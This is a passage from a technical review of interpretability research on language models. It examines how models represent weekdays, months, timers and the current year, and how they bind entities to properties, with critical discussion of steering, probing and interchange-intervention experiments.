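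An and colleagues therefore tested whether the steering also restricts the content of the model's answers to the target period. They measured the share of people and things in the answers that came from after that period, before and after removing the main style directions from the steering vector. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average share fell slightly, from 19.3 to 16.9 percent, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on those directions. But the share rose for the Old period, and it generally rose in Gemma-2 9B. They conclude that current models tie time period to style.

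The measure of knowledge has a problem too. An and colleagues report the share of items from after the target period and the share from that period or earlier. By their definitions, the two should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 87 percent for the main method in Qwen2.5-14B and 70 percent for a simpler method that uses only the instructed texts. Presumably some answers contained nothing the researchers could date, and counted as zero on both measures. If so, a steered model can score well on avoiding items from after the target period by writing about virtue in general terms, without naming anyone or anything.

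## Weekdays, months and timers

Unlike release years, weekdays and months are *cyclic*. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and January follows December, so these times fit naturally on a circle. Researchers can use calendar arithmetic to predict exactly what each edit to a model's representation should do.

### The week as a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $k$ at

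$$c_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

| Day | $k$ | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

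Each day forward is then a rotation by 51.4°. To find two days after Saturday, rotate Saturday's point $(x, y)$ by $\varphi = 102.9°$:

$$x\cos\varphi - y\sin\varphi = (-0.22)(-0.22) - (-0.97)(0.97) \approx 1$$

$$x\sin\varphi + y\cos\varphi = (-0.22)(0.97) + (-0.97)(-0.22) = 0$$

The result is Monday. On a straight line, the same sum gives 5 + 2 = 7, which is not a day, so the model would then have to subtract 7.

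### Moving a day around the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without looking specifically for calendars. They took the features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and from Mistral 7B, and grouped those that point in similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results. In both models, days and months lay around circles in calendar order. Few other groups had such a clear structure, and of the roughly 2,000 inspected in Mistral, only those for days and months stood out.

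Regularities in how people write about days might alone produce a circle in a model's representations, so a causal test is needed to show whether the model uses it. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of day and interval up to a week. They did the same for months, with intervals up to a year. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

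| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Asked which day is two days from Saturday, Mistral correctly answers Monday, while Llama answers Tuesday.

To change the day in a prompt, the researchers first reduced the activation at the day's name to its five main components, using a matrix $W$. They trained a linear probe $P$ to map these components to the day's point on the circle. The edit then sets the probe's reading to a new day $k'$:

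$$\tilde h = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\,(c_{k'} - P W \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over all prompts, and $P^{+}$ converts a position on the circle back into the five components. The edit also replaces the rest of the activation with its average, because other directions might still encode the original day.

Engels and colleagues tried every alternative day and month, which gave 294 edits for days and 1,584 for months. They measured how far each edit moved the model's preference from the old correct answer to the new one. In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, the edit had almost the same effect as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt with the new day. The effect fell around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 above the old one's after the edit, or odds of about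 13 to 1.

The circle edit also usually beat a swap of all five components, but this comparison is unfair because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the old day. The comparison with the whole activation is more informative, and it suggests that the circle holds most of the information about the day that later layers use.

The researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

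### Ordinary addition instead of rotation

These edits show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they compute the answer by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from interchange interventions at the final token. The researchers trained a method separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition to find a small subspace that holds each task's result. They then copied the contents of these subspaces between tasks. For example, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly.

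In the other direction, copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Two questions whose answer is March could give different numbers, 3 and 15, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, still yielded the correct sum, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

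Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the name of the day or month, but at the final token it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, and the sum was already present there after layer 18. This order is compatible with the earlier edits, because changing the day on the circle changes one of the numbers that the model adds. The swaps between tasks also support a shared variable, since the model uses the same representation of a sum for arithmetic, months, weekdays and hours. The researchers trained each subspace only on its own task, so they did not train for this transfer. But they studied only one model, and Mistral may compute its answers differently.

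### Between one day and the next

Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously, with meaningful points between the days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along this curve moved the model's answer through the intermediate days in order, whereas steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days.

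In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the smooth change results from steering close to the output. When they steered the same model in layer 2, its predictions hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Clock times shifted the activations along the circle by at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

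They also tested whether the shift affects the time of day the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally long shift along a direction that separates late times from early ones changed it by one to two hours. The circle therefore seems to encode which of the seven days it is, with the time of day stored elsewhere in this model.

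### Edits to the question and edits to the answer

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared two places to edit in three models. It used the month and day tasks and added one with hours on a clock. The table shows how often the unedited models answered correctly.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
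| Months | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Days | 86% | 59% | 77% |
| Clock | 95% | 80% | 76% |

An edit to the question changes, for example, "January" to "February" by adding the difference between their average activations at the month's name. An edit to the answer adds a vector at the final token, computed in the same way from prompts that the model answers with one month or another. If $s$ is a word's score before the edit and $s'$ its score after, the effect is

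$$C = (s'_{\text{new}} - s'_{\text{old}}) - (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

A positive value means the model's preference moved towards the new answer. In all three tasks, edits to the question had most of their effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer in the last third. This is consistent with a model that processes the month in early layers, moves the information to the final token, and forms the answer there. An edit fails if it comes after the last layer that uses the edited position, or before that position holds relevant information.

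The late edits may simply promote the word "February", as in the experiment that steered answers towards "left". The edits to the interval are better evidence about calendar knowledge. Changing "four" to "five" in a question about January should change the answer from May to June, and there is no obvious reason for a vector made from number words to favour June. These edits also worked in the early layers. However, Haim and McNamee report average changes in score, not how often the new month became the model's answer.

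They then changed only the direction of an activation or only its length. Changing the direction was enough for late edits to the answer, while changing the length did almost nothing anywhere. Direction-only edits to the question largely failed. This is puzzling because, if the activations for different months have similar lengths, giving "January" the average direction of "February" should produce nearly the same vector as the edit that worked. Haim and McNamee conclude that direction controls predictions mainly in late layers, but the early failure may be due to some detail of the method.

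### What exact answers allow

There are only seven days, so researchers can test every replacement, and arithmetic gives one right answer for each. Suppose an edit changes Saturday to Tuesday in a question that asks which day comes two days later. The answer should become Thursday, which a model guessing at random would give one time in seven. An edit that merely promoted the word "Tuesday" would fail, because the right answer is a different day. By contrast, when researchers change a song's year to 1995 and ask for the year, the expected answer is 1995 itself.

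The same simplicity limits what the results can show. The order of the days is a fixed convention, so the model does not have to track a changing situation. A weekday also has few other properties that an edit could disturb, unlike a city or a song. Both studies scored the edits by comparing only valid days, months or hours, so they could have missed an edit that made an unrelated word more likely than any of these.

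### Two timers in the same text

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents of short sentences that switch between English and German every three sentences and between the topics of house and field every four. The language timer counts the sentences since the last language switch, so it runs 0, 1, 2 and then restarts. The topic timer runs from 0 to 3, but the researchers analysed only the values from 0 to 2. Neither the schedule nor the counts are given in the text.

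The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, halfway through the layers of ten models. For each timer, the average activations for its three values define a plane. They removed one plane at a time from the activations and retrained the probe on what remained. They used different documents to find the plane, train the probe and test the probe. The table gives average accuracies; guessing would score 33.3 percent.

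| Timer | Intact | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing a timer's own plane eliminates most, but not all, of what a linear probe can read about that timer. Removing the other timer's plane makes almost no difference, although the two planes share some information. A probe could read the language timer from the topic plane alone with an accuracy 16.6 points above guessing, compared with 44.0 points from the language plane. Planes computed from shuffled labels gave about 11 points, so the overlap is small. Removing the topic plane barely reduces the probe's accuracy on the language timer because the same information is also available outside that plane.

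Zhang and Marin-Llobet then moved activations from the average for one timer value towards the average for another. The probe read the intended value after 94.2 percent of these edits, compared with 6.6 percent for random edits of the same length. Edits half that size left the probe's reading of the other timer unchanged in 93.2 percent of cases. These results concern only the probe's reading and don't show whether the edits also change what the model predicts.

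The models do learn something about the schedule. The researchers compared texts that switch language every three sentences with texts that switch every four, at points the same number of sentences after the last switch. When a switch was due in the three-sentence texts, all ten models favoured a sentence in the other language more strongly than at the same point in the four-sentence texts. The difference was 1.78 to 4.14 in log odds, after subtracting the same comparison one sentence earlier.

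If the models used the decoded timer for this, moving it from 1 to 2 should make a switch more likely. At full strength, the edit raised the log odds of a switch by 0.005 on average, or about half a percent in the odds. An edit of the same length along the topic timer raised them by 0.009. The language edit had a more positive effect than the topic edit in only five of the ten models. So the edit reliably changed the decoded timer but had no consistent effect on the output.

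This does not rule out that the models use a timer, because the edit changed only one token in one layer, and later layers could still use the text to count the sentences since the last switch. Like the wager experiment, this one lacked an edit known to change the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a related gap in Llama-3.2, where a probe can read the number of repeated words in the same layer in which the model's wrong answer forms.

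Other experiments have changed a stored length and the output with it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model further trained as an assistant. They gave it two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), followed by a third, which the model normally predicts will end at about the same length. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as when it was given the shorter strings.

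This is a directed change, and it came from an edit at the tokens where the model stores the length for later use. But the patch replaced the whole activation there, so a successful edit confined to a timer's plane would have been more specific evidence.

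## The current year

A model that continues "In 2019 there" has to choose between "was" and "will" without being given today's date. It needs something that functions as the current year, and so does a model that answers "What year is it?" If both answers depended on one stored year, that year would be a shared variable. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, mainly using OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public.

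### Two ways to find the year

The first task uses the prompt "In [year] there" and compares the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The *verb-tense year* is the earliest year $y$ at which the past tense becomes the less likely of the two:

$$c_{\text{tense}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

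In 13 pretrained models, this year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average.

The second task uses ten questions about the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Models that have only been pretrained get sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is". The *stated year* is the average of the model's answers, rounded to a whole year.

### Why the two answers agree

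OLMo2's pretraining has two stages, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, curated one. The model then goes through instruction training, where it learns from example requests and good responses. The table shows both years at each stage.

| Model and stage | Verb-tense year | Stated year (spread across prompts) | Probability of the stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
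| 1B, first stage | 2021 | 2015 (±2.3) | 4.3% |
| 1B, second stage | 2023 | 2011 (±15.0) | 6.1% |
| 1B, instruction-trained | within a year of 2023 | 2023 (±0) | 60.0% |
| 7B, first stage | 2022 | 2016 (±3.7) | 5.0% |
| 7B, second stage | 2024 | 2016 (±3.8) | 5.7% |
| 7B, instruction-trained | within a year of 2023 | 2023 (±0) | 52.5% |

After instruction training, the two years agree with each other and with the end of the training data in 2023. Each answer has its own explanation, so their agreement doesn't show that the model has a single belief about the date.

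The verb-tense year follows word counts in the pretraining text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that come directly after "In [year] there" in samples of that text. The counts switch from past to present or future tense at 2020 in the first stage of pretraining and at 2024 in the second. Counting years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence gives 2017 and 2023 instead. A table of word counts can therefore produce the switch without representing the present.

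The stated year depends on the instruction data, in which 2023 is the most common year. When the researchers shifted every year in these data by a constant and retrained OLMo2-1B, the stated year shifted by almost exactly the same amount. With 200 years added, the stated year was 2223.

The answers agree because both sets of text end at about the same time. Two separate variables could produce this, so agreement in behaviour does not imply a shared variable. Similarly, in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) edited models' knowledge to measure how far languages share a representation of facts. They found that models that answered consistently across languages did not necessarily have a shared representation, particularly when the languages used different scripts.

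Other tests of a model's sense of the present agree less well. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 about 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 for 4 percent of prompts and an older one for 81 percent. This may only reflect weaker knowledge of recent events. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of years are. Llama-3.1-70B distinguished years most sharply around 2010 and GPT-4o around 2024. The researchers interpret this point as the model's subjective present but caution that other properties of the numbers influence the estimates.

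### Swapping the year in the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search to study how OLMo2-7B chooses the tense. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It learns which part of an activation to swap in an interchange intervention. In this study, that part was a single direction. Training adjusts the direction, but not the model's weights, so that the swap makes the model choose the source prompt's tense as often as possible. With a base prompt about 1960 and a source prompt about 2030, a successful swap changes the past tense to the present or future. The researchers trained on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years between 1000 and 4000 and tested on 1,024 others. They repeated the search for every token and layer. At the last token of the year, a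 single direction was enough to control the tense from layer 4 to layer 22 of 32.

The table shows how often the swap gave the expected tense in four checks. The last two reuse the learned direction but take the source activation from a word ("In summary there") or from a number in a sum ("50 * 2 + 1066 is").

| Layer | Random direction | Untrained model | Words that are not years | Numbers in sums |
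|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 14% | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| 12 | 14% | 0% | 2% | 87% |
| 16 | 14% | 0% | 46% | 72% |
| 22 | 14% | 0% | 39% | 35% |
| 28 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Both prompts call for the same tense in 14 percent of the test pairs, so a random direction does no better than leaving the activation alone. The untrained model scores even lower, presumably because its most likely next token is almost never one of the five verbs, so outscoring it is an easy check to pass.

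The results for words are less reassuring than van Adrichem and colleagues suggest. They describe the peak of 46 percent as below random guessing, but an edit with no effect would score zero, because every base prompt in this check called for the past tense and every source for the present. The direction therefore seems to carry information about tense in some middle layers, even when it comes from a word like "summary". In the early layers it seems to carry the size of any four-digit number, since numbers in sums work nearly as well as years.

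The range of layers is also uncertain. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned swaps with copying the whole activation at the same place. In six small models, the learned swap had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At a verb in one film review, copying the whole activation produced 9 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input, while swapping the learned direction produced 86 percent. The swap is trained to have a larger effect, so it can pick out a part of the activation whose influence the other parts normally cancel. Van Adrichem and colleagues report no whole-activation swap for comparison, so their success at layer 22 doesn't show that the unedited model still reads the year from that token at such a late layer.

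Even a perfect result would be weak evidence that the model uses a representation of the current year. Choosing a tense requires the year in the prompt and some boundary between past and future. The swap replaces 1960 with 2030, but the boundary is the same in both runs. The boundary could be a stored current year that the model compares with the year in the prompt, or the model could have learned which tense goes with each year.

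### Looking for the source of the stated year

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used knockouts, a form of ablation. They set the output of the attention or MLP parts to zero at one token over five consecutive layers. In the verb-tense task, knockouts had the largest effects in early layers at the year and in later layers at the final token. This supports the view that the model processes the year in early layers and then passes the result to the final token, where it predicts the verb.

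For the stated year, they used four kinds of prompt: "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:". OLMo2 splits 2023 into the tokens "202" and "3", and the researchers looked only at the first. If $t^*$ is the three-digit prefix that the model originally favours, the effect of a knockout is

$$|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|, \qquad m = p(t^*) - \sum_{t \neq t^*} p(t)$$

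where the sum covers all other year prefixes. The strongest effects often came from the first token, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, so a knockout there may disturb almost any task. The other important tokens and layers were similar within each kind of prompt but differed between kinds. The researchers conclude that the stated year has no consistent pathway.

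This is weak evidence that no such pathway exists. The score counts any disturbance, even if the model doesn't switch to another year, and the model may store the same information at different tokens when prompts are worded differently. The knockouts also appear to use OLMo2-7B before instruction training, when the stated year still varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers did not try to learn a swap for the stated year, so the comparison between the tasks is uneven.

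### Trying to change the year

The editing experiments, mostly on OLMo2-1B, are more informative. The simplest used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that said "The current year is" followed by a target between 1900 and 2250. In a model that had seen such prompts during instruction training, this set the stated year correctly for 94.6 percent of the 351 targets, but the verb-tense year for only 1.7 percent. The verb-tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target.

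The researchers also tried the shifted instruction data and two kinds of weight edit, which rewrite associations stored in the model. One edit changed how the model completes "The current year is", and the other changed which tense goes with which year. Each cell of the table gives the stated year first and the verb-tense year second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted data | Edit to stated year | Edit to verb tense |
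|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The edit to the stated year succeeded for all eight targets and left the verb-tense year between 2020 and 2023. The edit to verb tense brought the verb-tense year within six years of every target and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

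Shifting the data moved both years together for some future targets, including 2029 and 2041. However, the verb-tense year marks only the first switch in predicted tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored the predicted tenses for all years from 1900 to 2250, with 0 as a perfect match. The model shifted to 2041 scored 1.24, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving both tenses equal odds (assuming natural logarithms). It must therefore have confidently predicted the wrong tense for many years.

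System prompts had more effect on verb tense in some other models. The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, none with extra training for this task. For six of them, the table shows how often the prompt set each year exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Verb-tense year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
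| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues summarise these results as a failure to shift the verb-tense year. This fairly describes Qwen3.5-9B, but not Qwen3.5-27B or Gemma3-4B. If the prompt had no effect on a model's verb-tense year, that year would match only one of the 351 targets. Qwen3.5-27B matched more than half, and in Gemma3-4B the prompt set the verb-tense year more often than it set the stated year.

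### One current year or two

The prompts and weight edits changed one answer and left the other almost the same. If both answers depended on one stored year, changing that year would have changed both, so the answers depend on different representations.

The claim about what a shared variable would do follows from its definition, and the results for OLMo2-1B are clear. But the argument also assumes that at least one intervention changed the stored year, which is doubtful. The model may copy the stated year from the system prompt. The edit to "The current year is" may only attach a new number to those words. The edit to verb tense trained the model on most of the years between the old boundary and the new one, so it could have changed the tense for each year separately without moving a stored boundary.

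As a further reason for caution, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a simple weight edit can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, whether or not the edited weights store the fact.

The strongest alternative reading is that the model stores one current year and normally uses it for both answers, but each intervention overrode only one answer at a later step. In support of this reading, OLMo2-1B still gave 2021 for all nine prompts that produced a year after van Adrichem and colleagues removed every training example containing a number of 1000 or more from the instruction data. That year must have come from pretraining, yet the most common year after "In" in the second-stage text was 2010. Instruction training may have taught the model to report a year it had already stored. It may also have made the model reproduce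 a phrase from the web, such as "the current year is 2021", and the model gave its answers an average probability of only 19 percent.

For OLMo2-1B, the verb-tense year and the stated year still seem more likely to come from two separate sources. After pretraining, its verb-tense year was 2023, while its stated year averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. Word counts already explain the verb-tense year, so a stored current year would add little to the explanation. The evidence for separate sources is much less clear in Qwen3.5-27B, where one sentence in the prompt often changes both answers.

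Swapping the current year itself would be a better test. Researchers could run Qwen3.5-27B with system prompts that give different years and find the part of its activations that controls which year it says it is. They could then copy that part from a run set in 1988 into one set in 2023, just before the model continues "In 2005 there". If the model uses the same variable to state the year and to choose the tense, "was" should become "will".

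## Which property belongs to which entity

Most texts mention several people or things with different properties. For example, a model might read "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and then have to name the city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", it needs to link each person to the right country. This link is called *binding*.

Storing the names alone is not enough. If Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, the prompt would contain the same two people and the same two countries. A model that simply added up a vector for each name would end up with the same total in both cases:

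$$v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{Thailand}} = v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Thailand}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{France}}$$

Since the link exists only in the prompt, something in the activations has to pair the names with the countries.

### Swapping the labels

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label. If $k$ is 0 for the first pair in the text and 1 for the second, the activations at a name $e$ and a country $a$ are

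$$h_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ vectors encode who or what is mentioned, and the *binding vectors* $b$ encode the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

Most of the tests used Llama 30B, which had only been pretrained. Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activations at one person's country with those at the corresponding country in another prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital for that person and still answered correctly for the other person.

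They also tested whether the model pairs names with countries by their positions. Attention uses numerical codes for the tokens' positions, and the researchers gradually changed these codes to move the two names past each other. This hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect because the model tended to favour the later country, so the researchers corrected their accuracy scores for this preference.

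The most direct test swapped the labels. Subtracting the activation at the first name from the activation at the second, and averaging over many prompts with different names, gives roughly $b_E(1) - b_E(0)$. Adding this difference at the first name and subtracting it at the second should swap their labels, and the same method works for the countries. The table shows how often the model still preferred the original answer.

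| Labels exchanged | Expected answer for Alice | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | 99% | 100% | |
| Countries | Bangkok | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| Names | Bangkok | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Both | Paris | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

The scores compare only the two capitals, so a model that had lost the links would choose the original answer about half the time. Scores near zero mean that the tested model almost always chose the other person's city. The last row is particularly convincing because each edit alone reverses the answers but the two together restore them, which could not happen if the edits only damaged the links. The edits also can't work by promoting a particular word, since the same vectors work for different countries and the capitals' names don't appear in the prompt.

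Swapping the links also affects later reasoning steps. In a harder version of the task, Llama 65B also received facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and had to name Alice's favourite colour. Exchanging the labels of either the names or the countries cut the share of original answers from 73 and 79 percent to between 24 and 28 percent. Exchanging both brought it back to 71 and 77 percent.

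In another version, each sentence gave a name, a country and a hobby, and the question could ask for any of the three. The swap reversed at least 97 percent of answers in every case. This is good evidence of a shared variable, because the links support questions in both directions.

The labels even carry over between tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with vectors from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 percent with labels from a task about food preferences and 71 percent with labels from one about coloured shapes. The tested task's own labels gave 88 percent, and random vectors gave 31 percent.

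But models don't always use such labels. In a multiple-choice task, a version of Llama 13B trained to follow instructions seemed to store each option's letter directly at the end of the option's text. Replacing the activations there with those from a prompt with the letters reversed almost completely reversed the answers. If the model had been using labels, this should have had no effect, because each option had the same text and place in the list in both prompts.

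### Stepping through a list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a simple signal for the order of object-box pairs can control which answer the model gives. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as "the coffee is in Box Z", and then asked what one box contains. Using principal component analysis, they found a direction in the middle layers of Llama-2 7B along which the activation at the box's name in the question increases with the box's place in the list.

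They then pushed the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. The table shows one of their examples.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The third step repeats an answer because each place in the list covers a range of values, and the push didn't move the activation far enough to reach the next range. Across the whole dataset, each object's score was highest at roughly the matching number of steps. The changes are directed, and the different step sizes partly serve as controls for one another.

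The signal doesn't simply encode the token's position. Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, which shifted every token but kept the boxes in the same order. The signal's value along the direction had almost no correlation with the size of the shift.

They also wrote texts that mention the same objects and boxes without linking them, for example by saying that they are "scattered around". The order signals of each object and its former box were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The signal therefore mainly reflects the order in which things appear, whether or not the text links them.

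Because the edit is in the question, pushing Box Z one step has the same effect as asking about the second box, so the experiment also can't show whether the model now represents the stone as being in Box Z or is looking up a different box. Feng and Steinhardt's edits are better evidence about the stored links because they changed the activations in the description.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extended the idea to texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the activations at the facts form a rough grid, with one direction for the person's place in the text and another for the type of fact. Moving an activation along either direction raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell and lowered the original answer's score. Disturbing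 the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect. The signal therefore encodes more than the order of the people, but each cell has a row number and a column number instead of a meaning like "birthplace".

### Reading out whole statements

If binding vectors show which words belong together, a probe should be able to combine those words into statements such as "Carol lives in Italy". Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built such a probe in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) for Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their method uses ordinary probes to detect the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text. It then assigns each country, job and food to a person by measuring how well their binding vectors match.

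To find where the labels lie, the researchers first erased the links in texts about two people by moving both labels to their midpoint. They then added a small vector $x$ at a name and $y$ at a country, with the opposite changes for the other pair. If $F(x, y)$ is the average probability of the correct answers, the matrix

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial y_j}$$

shows which directions at the name and the country restore the link when they change together. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace.

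Feng and colleagues tested this subspace with interchange interventions in texts about three people. They swapped its contents between two names and checked that each person got the other's country while the third person's answer stayed correct. Fifty dimensions were enough, while random subspaces of any size failed to swap the links without also swapping the names. They had found the subspace using only texts about two people, so it generalises to a third. A subspace that distributed alignment search learned from the same kind of text could not swap the second and third people.

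The researchers then used the probe to read six statements from each text. They compared it with asking the model for each fact, both normally and after adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The table shows how often each method got all six statements right.

| Text | Probe | Asking | Probe, with instruction | Asking, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
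| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

Most of the probe's mistakes on the stories were partial, and for the English stories its statements still largely overlapped with the true ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent the text faithfully even when their answers are false.

That is reasonable as a claim about what can be decoded, but the interventions tested only the links. No experiment changed a complete statement and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. The false answers also don't show that the correct statements go unused, since the model may need the right answer to produce the opposite one.

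The probe's measure of matching is also imperfect. With three people in the text, it didn't clearly distinguish the second from the third, although swaps in the same subspace did. The subspace may contain directions that have nothing to do with binding, or it may capture only part of the signal.

### The attention heads behind an answer

These studies show where a model holds a link but not how it uses the link to produce an answer. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the process through the attention heads of Llama-7B, again using texts with seven boxes. If the question is "Box F contains the", four groups of heads work in sequence:

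1. At the earlier mention of Box F, the first group gathers information from the surrounding clause.
2. At "F" in the question, the second group uses this to detect the position of the right object.
3. At the final token, the third group receives the position.
4. The last group, also at the final token, attends to the object at that position and copies it into the answer.

To find the heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signals on individual paths between them with signals from a prompt with different boxes and objects, and looked for the paths where this hurt performance most. They then dropped the heads that contributed little, which left 72, and tested these with every other attention head set to its average activity.

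| Model | Further training | Full model | 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The same heads account for most of the accuracy in all four models, so further training mainly improved a process that the pretrained model already had. Random sets of heads scored 0 or 1 percent, but this control is easy to beat. Naming one of the seven objects at random would score 14 percent, so the models in those tests had presumably stopped naming objects from the list.

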